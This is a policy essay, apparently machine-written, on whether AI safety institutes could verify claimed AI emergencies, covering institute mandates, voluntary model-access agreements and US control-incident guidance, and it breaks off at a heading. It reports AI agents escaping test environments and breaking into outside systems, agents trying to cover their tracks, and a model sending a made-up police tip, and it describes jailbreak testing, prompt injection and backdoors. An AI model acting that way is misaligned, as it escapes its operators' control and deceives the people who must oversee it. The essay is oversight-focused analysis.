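# Could the AI Safety Institute Network Verify Claimed AI Emergencies?

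## What a verifier must do, and what the institutes are

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first ones around the time of a summit in November 2023. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 ten of these bodies formed an international network ("the Network"). Institute staff normally test what a new model can do, for instance in hacking, and report the results to governments and to the company that built it. Most of the institutes have no regulatory powers.

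In 2026, AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions on a computer with little supervision) broke out of their test environments and into the systems of outside organisations, and politicians began to argue about emergency powers over AI. These events suggested that the institutes could also serve as incident verifiers for claimed AI emergencies. A claimed AI emergency is a public statement by a government or company that an AI system has caused, or is about to cause, serious harm that calls for exceptional measures. An incident verifier examines the evidence for such a claim and says publicly whether it holds and how confident it is in that finding. The institutes are natural candidates because they employ people who know how advanced models behave. It is much less clear that they could do the job, or that a sceptical public would believe them if they did.

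### Why a claim needs checking

People who live near a river can see a flood for themselves. If an AI agent gets into a power company's control system, however, the evidence is in server logs, in the records of whoever runs the model, and perhaps in intelligence reports. Hardly any voters or legislators will ever read these, so they have to rely on someone else's account.

Whoever declares an emergency may have a good deal to gain. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an October 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that American states wrote many of their emergency statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, and that these laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares a disaster under such a law may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.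 Limits have tended to come late. Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days in 2021, after the governor had already used the powers during the pandemic. For AI, the commentary proposes that emergency powers could depend on findings by a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved, and that a declaration should lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short window, such as 14 days. The first proposal has a gap, because it doesn't require the body to be independent of the governor, who would gain the powers.

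Governments do not always seek such powers. In September 2026 a Liberal Democrat peer, Lord Clement-Jones, tabled an amendment that would have let the British state order an emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model. Ministers rejected it, saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", LBC reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). Some leaders dismiss the danger altogether. Donald Trump told a technology summit that same month that fears about AI were "all a hoax", though two months later his task force was looking for ways to persuade critical industries such as banking and energy to report AI-driven attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax' Before His Task Force Confronted Rogue Agents*. IBTimes UK also noted that OpenAI and other developers disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, sometimes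 only once independent researchers had found them. A verifier would therefore need to be able to confirm emergencies that governments or companies want to play down, as well as reject ones they have exaggerated.

### Who makes the claim

The claimant could be a developer, the institute's own government, or a foreign government, and the difficulty of checking changes with each.

A developer knows more than anyone about its own model, but it also has the most at stake in how its account is received. An alarming account might support rules that its rivals would also have to obey, and a reassuring one might help it keep customers and avoid lawsuits. Some of what developers say is also prediction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, and argued that the industry should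 slow down. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Because a predicted event has left no logs to inspect, a verifier could only test whether existing models have the abilities that the prediction requires, which is close to what the institutes already do.

When the claim comes from the institute's own government, the institute works for the party it is checking. That government may also share the developer's interests. In one of the European role-playing exercises run by the research organisation RAND, the state had publicly backed and funded the company whose model was causing the trouble, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that officials also could not evaluate the model's risks independently and had to rely on the developer's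 own assessments, which were voluntary and potentially biased.

A foreign government's claim is harder to verify because the damaged systems and witnesses are abroad, and the verifier sees only what that government chooses to hand over. The claim may also be an accusation against a rival.

### Four questions

Whoever makes the claim, a verifier may have to say whether the event happened, whether an AI system caused it, whether a person directed that system, and whether the danger is continuing. Each question needs a separate answer and level of confidence, because the evidence can be strong for one and weak for another.

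Even establishing whether an event happened can be difficult. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a defence conference in London about a simulated test in which an AI-equipped drone "killed" its human operator because the operator kept stopping it from scoring points. Several news outlets repeated the story. An Air Force spokesperson then said that it had run no such simulation, and Hamilton explained that he had been describing a thought experiment (Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* covers the retraction). The correction came quickly, but from the Air Force, which had its own reputation to protect. In a case with higher stakes, an outsider would want more than a denial from the organisation concerned.

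The question of cause came up in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and stolen some of its data. OpenAI, which used the platform, asked whether it had been affected. It did not yet know that the agents were its own, according to Babel's *A fear of AI has overshadowed wars in the US*. Investigators later found that nearly 700 OpenAI agents had taken part and had tried to cover their tracks. Hugging Face could therefore say early on that an AI agent was behind the attack, but not whose agent it was, which a legislature would need to know to decide which company or country to act against.

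Direction is harder still to establish. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. The Korea Times sets that beside the incidents of July 2026, in which agents at Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond the tasks their testers had given them. A headline writer could call both of these AI attacks, but the former is espionage with a new tool, while the latter is what three US agencies call a control incident. In guidance of 16 October 2026 they define it as an event in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits their operator imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. (SI stands for "super intelligence",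 the term that US federal agencies have used for artificial intelligence since 2026; in their documents it does not mean AI beyond human ability.)

The definition is clear enough, but it is hard to apply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test objective that people had set, but nobody had chosen their methods, so a yes or no answer on whether people directed the attack would mislead. A state that deliberately sent an agent into a rival's power grid would also have good reason to make the attack look like an accident.

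The best evidence that this distinction matters comes from a set of exercises that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe. At RAND they ran the same scenario four times with different groups, about fifty people in all, who included current and former senior US officials. The participants played the president's top national security advisers. They learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could tell them who was responsible. Their preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and the responses were incompatible:

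- If China had done it, participants regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agent spread.

A two-hour game with an invented plot gives a good idea of what officials would demand to know and how badly a wrong answer could turn out, but it cannot show what a real cabinet would do.

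In all four runs the participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Smith and colleagues found that this uncertainty inclined participants towards more aggressive action, even where the action would be disruptive. A claimant who wants sweeping powers therefore benefits from leaving the question open. Unlike the other questions, this one has to be asked again whenever a government seeks to extend its powers, because the agent may have disappeared or copied itself elsewhere since the last check.

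### A 72-hour example, and six requirements

In a hypothetical case, a government announces that a rogue AI agent has disabled part of the country's power grid. It asks the legislature to grant it emergency powers within 72 hours. It publishes no logs, saying they would help an attacker.

Everyone agrees that the blackout happened, but not on whether software or a failed transformer caused it, whether the software was an AI agent, whether someone sent it, or whether it is still inside the network. Seventy-two hours is very little time to settle these questions. By Babel's account, OpenAI needed almost a week to find and shut down its own agents after they attacked Hugging Face. A verifier in the invented case would probably have to give the legislature a provisional answer and correct it later.

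Legislators could immediately approve measures that make sense whoever is to blame, and hold back the broader powers until they had a finding. The RAND participants identified such measures, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that an attacker may have compromised.

To produce a finding that deserves belief, a verifier needs six things.

1. A mandate to investigate. Someone must have the job of opening an inquiry, preferably without waiting for the claimant's invitation.
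2. Access to the model. Investigators need to run the system that supposedly did the damage, in the version and with the tools it had at the time, to see whether it could have done it.
3. Power to compel evidence. In the RAND exercises the participants expected the US government to depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. An owner who fears liability may prefer not to share it.
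4. Forensic skill. Measuring what a model can do is different work from reconstructing what one did last Tuesday from partial logs, some of which the agents may have tampered with.
5. Independence from the claimant. The claimant should not be able to dismiss the investigators, cut their budget or edit their report.
6. A way to reach and publish a finding with others. Few people abroad will take one government's word about an attack on its own grid, and a confidential finding does nothing for the legislators who have to vote.

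Meeting one requirement does little to make up for missing another. An excellent forensic team without logs can only comment on press releases, and a team with every log but no freedom to publish cannot tell the public what it found. The importance of each requirement also depends on who is making the claim. The power to compel disclosure matters most when a developer is withholding records, while independence matters more when an institute is checking its own government. Verifying a foreign government's claim depends largely on having partners who can see the evidence and sign the result.

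### How the institutes arose

None of the founding governments designed its institute to verify claimed emergencies. Britain set up what it calls the world's first AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with an initial £100 million and a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", as reported in Euronews' *World leaders agree to launch network of AI safety institutes* (2024). The institute was meant to tell ministers what was coming. The American institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk, and sits inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Japan and Singapore followed with their own institutes, and the European Union created an AI office with a safety unit, as the Atlantic Council recounts.

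On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such bodies together. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which they signed and the UK government published, lists "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps that cooperation "may include". The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, is firmer, stating that the network's work "will include" monitoring incidents.

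That item had gone by the Network's first meeting, held six months later in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 with the United States as chair. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the agenda covered synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and risk assessment. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as "technical organisations" and the Network as a forum for bringing expertise together. They chose four areas of work: research, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. They did not mention monitoring or investigating incidents. They affirmed the Seoul statement and said they were building on it, so one could argue that they still supported the idea, but they did not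 make it a priority at the meeting.

The two institutes that matter most for verification differ greatly in size. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported in mid-2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, gets $10 million a year and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Neither has regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes.

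The Network's membership has barely changed. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed in Seoul but joined at the launch. Germany and Italy had signed but were not separate founding members, though both belong to the European Union. The same ten were members in December 2025, when the Network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). They were still members when the Network met in Seoul in 2026 (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). China is not a member, so if Beijing announced an AI emergency,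 or another government blamed one on China, the Network's investigators would have no Chinese colleagues within the Network to ask for the logs.

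## What the institutes are mandated to do, and how that has shifted

Since the Network's launch, governments have renamed the UK institute once, the US institute twice and the Network itself once. The first three changes removed "safety", and the latest removed "AI". An institute's work can change independently of its name, so the tasks before and after each change need comparing. For a claimed emergency, it matters most whether those tasks include investigating incidents.

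### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He explained it ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name, "AI Security Institute", better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

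As Kyle's wording implies, much of this was existing work under a more fitting label, but he also made changes. He set up a team on criminal misuse, which would do research with the Home office (the interior ministry), and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Open models are those that anyone can download and run on their own machines. He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department.

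An incident verifier could manage without expertise in bias or free speech, but it would need an interest in AI systems that act on their own. Kyle kept that subject. He cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The instruction about open models would also help if an emergency involved a system that no company controls.

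### The United States, June 2025 and autumn 2026

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave a more combative reason for renaming the American institute on 3 June 2025. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

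Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the old institute as working to understand AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them. The renamed centre still does testing, and the U.S. Department of Commerce lists its tasks as including making voluntary agreements with developers, writing security guidelines, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included an advocacy group's reaction that the core mission would continue under a new name.

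That is only partly true, because the list also includes what appear to be new tasks, which concern rivalry more than risk. The centre must assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, including for backdoors (hidden weaknesses planted deliberately). It must also judge the state of international AI competition and defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. If Washington blamed a Chinese AI system for an attack, the centre would therefore have a clear mandate to examine that system. But people in Beijing, and perhaps in Brussels, would have grounds to doubt the findings of a body that also represents American interests abroad.

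The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Unlike Kyle, it did not mention AI systems that escape their operators' control. A NIST consortium later took up that subject. In May 2026, NIST renamed its AI Safety Consortium, a body of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* listed six task groups, none of them devoted to agents. By October the consortium also had a Task Group 8, on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, according to ExecutiveGov.

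The centre's second change of name followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) required federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in official communications. The stated reason, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that the new term better captures the technology's promise. The newspaper itself says Trump wanted to improve public opinion of AI, at a time when 71% of respondents to one poll preferred stricter guardrails.

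The order changed the label but gave NIST's centre no new task. It relies on the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence and so covers the same technologies, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains. NIST said it was updating its communications as directed, and by 16 October the centre was publishing under its present name.

The label could still cause confusion in an emergency. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that significantly exceeds human abilities. If an American agency announced an "SI control incident", people abroad might think that such an AI had escaped, when the agency meant that a coding agent had left its test environment. The official meaning may also change, because the order told Trump's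 science adviser to propose a new legal definition.

### The Network, December 2025

UK AISI announced the Network's new name on 8 December 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that the new name drops the word "safety". The UK government said the members wanted the science of measuring and evaluating AI to keep pace with the technology.

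In practice the Network narrowed its work. It kept the two of its four original areas that concerned testing, but the December announcement does not mention the other two, safety research and wider inclusion. Britain, as coordinator, promised to help shape rigorous approaches to measurement, but the announcement gave it no authority over the other members.

The Network's output since then matches its new name. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. At its Seoul meeting later that year, members discussed the difficulty of evaluating AI agents. The Network also completed its first best-practice guide, which UK AISI (2026) said would help the growing number of outside organisations that test models. Shared methods like these would help several institutes find out whether a model was capable of a particular attack, but would be much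 less useful for finding out whether it had carried one out.

The members also give different accounts of what the Network is for. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said its mission was to make trust the foundation of progress. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the US centre takes part to further technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values" and "counter authoritarian influence". A government outside the Western alliances would find it easier to accept a finding from a network with the mission Narayan described than from one with the US centre's aims.

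### Does any mandate cover incidents?

None of these texts includes a mandate for an institute to investigate incidents. The US centre has come closest to having one. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House said the government should prepare for AI failures that might disrupt critical services, but it gave NIST and its centre the narrower job of working with industry so that standards and response frameworks account for AI (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop, 2026).

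More than 400 people attended that workshop, and some warned that agents might fail faster than human responders could react. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST next plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction, and to examine what AI systems should log to help investigators. All of this is advice on how other organisations should respond.

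Japan AISI has taken a similar approach. In its AI-IRS framework, it assumes that incidents are inevitable and proposes judging AI systems by whether people can see what a system is doing and contain it. The institute warns that an organisation without these abilities may not know how far an incident has spread, and may shut down much more than it needs to. A government that declares a national emergency without knowing the facts could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

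An institute could still look into an incident if its government asked it to. But it would have no duty to investigate on its own initiative, and a government that preferred not to know could avoid asking.

### The American practices of October 2026

The guidance of 16 October 2026 that defined control incidents also sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling them. The US centre issued the guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices are mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

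National Law Review explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, for example when an AI agent breaks into another company's network. Control incidents do not have to involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include operating machinery in unauthorised ways and making unauthorised payments. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

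The agencies interpret "uninstructed" strictly, and count an action as instructed even if an adversary caused it by trickery. An event is therefore not a control incident if the damage results from an agent obeying a command hidden in a web page (a "prompt injection") or from a backdoor someone planted in the model.

This makes the term hard to use while the cause of an event is in dispute. Suppose an agent opens valves at a water plant. To call this a control incident, investigators have to show that the operator did not order it, that no hidden command reached the agent, and that nobody had tampered with the model beforehand. For that they would need a record of everything the agent had read, and probably the model itself. Until they have checked, "control incident" is only a hypothesis, so a government that uses the term on the first day is claiming something it probably doesn't know yet.

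The definition may also affect what developers report. An incident counts as a control incident only if the agent acted on its own, and a developer would usually rather say that hackers had tricked it. A company that settles too quickly on the hacking explanation might never file a control incident report, although other laws on cyber incidents could still require it to disclose the event.

Several of the practices would make a verifier's work much easier if developers followed them:

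- Developers should preserve the model, its saved intermediate versions and its test environment, to the extent that an investigation requires.
- They should keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering and are detailed enough to reconstruct what each agent did, including actions that the controls blocked.
- They should have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with AI models from a different family, since a model related to the suspect might share its faults.
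- They should check whether similar agents were involved.

A developer that has had an incident should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised and meet any legal reporting duties. The agencies then ask it to share details voluntarily with the US centre and with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. They want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on the fact that it got into a system. That is the right information for deciding whether anyone directed an attack. But the practices address developers, so they don't require the centre to check a report or publish a conclusion.

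A voluntary report may also come too late to help in an emergency. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. In another case, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia, and even a willing developer could not have reported it during the 72 days before anyone detected it.

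The same article counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Yet the guidance is for developers, not for victims. The author argues that it also overlooks the victim's own record of which accounts and access keys an intruder used, which is good evidence. The agent does not write that record, so it is harder for the agent to falsify. The author works for a company that stands to gain if businesses spend more on security, but the argument is sound for a verifier, because logs that the developer does not hold can be used to check what the developer reports.

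National Law Review expects courts and insurers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which would give developers a reason to follow them. But it also advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege (the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential). A developer that did this might keep all the right evidence and still refuse to show outsiders its conclusions.

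### The British plans of October 2026

Four days before the American agencies published their practices, the Cabinet Office and the digital ministry issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It says the British government is working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, together with UK AISI, which had moved to the Cabinet Office that July, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The government said such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are designed to handle, and that responding to it would require new expertise and capabilities.

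The government also promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near-misses, and to support the field of "AI verification", which deals with claims about how developers have built and tested their systems. Work in this field could help test a company's assurance that a model was safe, but it would not establish who attacked a hospital.

ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that UK AISI had regained early access to American models. It also quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, who objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and that it might apply only to the operators of essential services and not to the AI companies. Leaving out the AI companies would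 be a serious gap, because victims, like Hugging Face in July, may not know whose agent has broken in.

Her criticism was fair when she made it. Miller notes in *Cyber security* that the House of Lords has since added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government gather information about incidents caused by a loss of control of AI agents. Companies would still report near-misses voluntarily, if at all.

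Neither country has a complete arrangement. The Americans have told developers what evidence to keep and where to send it, but have not told the US centre to investigate. The British have involved their institute in planning a response, but their October announcement did not oblige developers to keep or hand over anything.

### Closer to emergencies, and closer to secrecy

The turn towards security has put the institutes in regular contact with the organisations that deal with attacks. Kyle listed the NCSC, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory among the UK institute's partners, and both October announcements paired an institute with its country's cyber security agency. If AI agents attacked a hospital, staff at UK AISI would already know whom to call. Some of the evidence might also be in intelligence reports that only people with security clearance can read. An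 institute that avoided working closely with the security agencies might be more widely trusted, but it could have little evidence to examine.

But those agencies do much of their work in secret, and in the United States they have gained control over part of the testing. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the process, and NIST is only one of several bodies they must consult. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to publish anything.

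After an AI-driven cyberattack, investigators would want to know early on whether the suspected model was capable of it. The US centre, CAISI, can still run unclassified tests, but the government's most authoritative answer may now be secret. CAISI's own work has also moved toward classified testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. According to TechRadar, Trump also made a review of how AI companies report breaches part of the work of a task force under the Director of National Intelligence.

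Working with intelligence agencies does not rule out publishing findings, since the NSA helped publish the October practices. But unlike that general advice, a finding about a particular attack might reveal how an agency gathers intelligence.

Security partners could help check a developer's account by comparing the company's logs with what they know about hostile hackers. But if the government had declared the emergency, the institute might be working alongside the agencies that supplied the evidence, and legislators would have to trust a conclusion without seeing the grounds for it. That danger is greater in the United States, where an executive order already makes the key measurements classified. In October, Britain was still working out how it would respond to an agent incident, so it could still give UK AISI a duty to publish its findings.

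## Access to models through voluntary testing agreements

A verifier needs access to the model that supposedly did the damage. UK AISI and the US centre are better placed to get that access than almost anyone else outside the AI companies, because developers routinely let them examine new models before release. But this access is voluntary, and in September 2026 the White House asked two developers to stop sharing new models with Britain until American officials had reviewed them.

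### How a test works

Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release, begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The US centre has similar agreements.

The developer then supplies the model, though often not the version that customers will use. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters to catch what gets through. These safeguards make a model's abilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Some cooperation goes further than supplying a model. Whittaker, in *Government–industry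 collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with both institutes in 2025 to strengthen their safeguards, and notes that developers had given "deep system access" for this kind of work.

Next, the testers set the model tasks and try to bypass any remaining safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes hacking tasks at UK AISI that range from apprentice level to work that would need a person with up to ten years' experience, as well as tests covering biology, chemistry and signs of autonomous behaviour. The institute also measures how long its staff take to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safety rules on many kinds of request.

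The testers report their findings to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before release. In the United States, experts from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes. The developer decides how to respond to the findings and feedback.

The public sees only part of the results. UK AISI publishes some findings, and developers include others in the "system card", the technical document released with a new model. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. Ministers sometimes use the results too. The UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cited the institute's tests of Mythos as evidence of a substantial advance in hacking ability, about a week after Anthropic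 announced the model. A verifier that could publish as quickly in an emergency would be very useful, but the institute could start early on Mythos because it already had the model.

### Neither institute has a legal right to a model

Neither the British nor the American institute has a legal mandate to test models before release, and a developer that declines to submit one breaks no law. People could easily assume the tests are legally required because they happen regularly and ministers often talk about them.

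*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has a section on the lack of statutory powers for model access. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee concluded that UK AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation. Ministers had known about the gap since at least July 2025, when an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, at the point of use.

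At the end of November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A month earlier, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, his AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that Britain created factory inspectors in 1833 because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone capable of enforcing them. UK AISI, by contrast, has the experts but no law to enforce.

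In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 promised a process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order made the process voluntary and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* explains. But companies soon had less choice in practice, as later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's executives said the voluntary framework did not yet exist.

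By August the government was also approving the lists of organisations that got early access to the most capable models, according to sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Although the White House still called participation voluntary, an American developer might find it hard to refuse a request from Washington. That pressure would come from the White House, as the US centre has no power of its own to demand a model.

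### The American agreements

The US centre began its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. After the change of administration, it renegotiated both to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that both were "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

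On 5 May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that the developers had not yet released.

The agreements also allow the centre to assess models after release. This may be more useful to a verifier than testing before release, because a model that causes an emergency could have been in use for months, and its developer may have updated it several times since the first test. The centre could ask to examine the current version without negotiating a new agreement. However, the centre's announcement gave no deadline for supplying a model and no penalty for refusing, so it is unclear how much the agreements would help if a developer were reluctant.

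Transformer reported that later in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that described the three new agreements. The testing seems to have continued, since two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer in July that it was going on as before. The announcement also survives in an emailed bulletin from CAISI. Still, the removal is awkward for a body that might have to show at short notice that it has an agreement to examine a company's model.

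### What the institutes would bring to an emergency

An institute that has already tested a model knows roughly what it can do. If a government claimed that the model had found an unknown flaw in a grid operator's software and used it to cut the power, the institute could check its records for whether the model had done anything comparable in testing. Its investigators would also have some idea of what to look for if they had seen the model overstep its limits. UK AISI, for example, has published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

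The testers would also have practical advantages. They already have contacts at the company who know them, as well as the secure computers, practice networks and scoring methods that the tests require. Setting all this up from scratch could easily take longer than the 72 hours that legislators have in the hypothetical blackout case.

If the model succeeds in testing, it could have carried out the attack, but so could any other model of similar ability, and perhaps a human hacker. If it fails at much simpler tasks, the claim that it carried out the attack looks doubtful, though the testers may have given it worse tools or instructions than the attacker did. Findings based on capability alone should therefore be cautious.

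### What they would lack

The most obvious gap is the lack of logs from the claimed emergency itself, since testing only produces records of the tests. CAISI's description of its agreements mentions evaluations, research and information-sharing, but not incident logs. A cooperative developer might hand them over anyway, but whether an institute could require this depends on its compulsory powers.

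The institute would probably not have the agent's surrounding software either. An agent is a model plus software that gives it instructions, memory, tools and access to accounts. A model that is harmless with one set of software may be dangerous with another. Testers could learn about the model by running it in their own software, but to reproduce an incident they would also need the operator's software and settings.

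Some models never reach the institutes, or reach them too late. The agents that escaped in July 2026 were being tested by their own developers, and an examination in the weeks before release may come after that kind of accident. The US centre's work on unreleased models only partly closes this gap, because the developer still chooses what to submit. The Commons committee listed weak controls on training, testing and internal use among the ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

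An institute can test an open-weight model without permission because anyone can download it. The US centre has published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technology. But anyone can also retrain a downloaded copy, and a thief can retrain a stolen one, so a test of the original may be a poor guide to what the altered version can do. If a copy runs on a criminal's computers, the original developer will have no logs of what it did.

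American policymakers have paid less attention to open models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that the administration's planned security review would apply only to models their developers tightly control. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* describes the same limit.

Finally, a developer may have no agreement. Meta, for example, was not among the five companies that had agreements with the US centre in May 2026. If suspicion fell on a closed model from a company outside that group, the centre would have to negotiate access during the emergency or test only the version available to ordinary customers.

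### The dispute over British access

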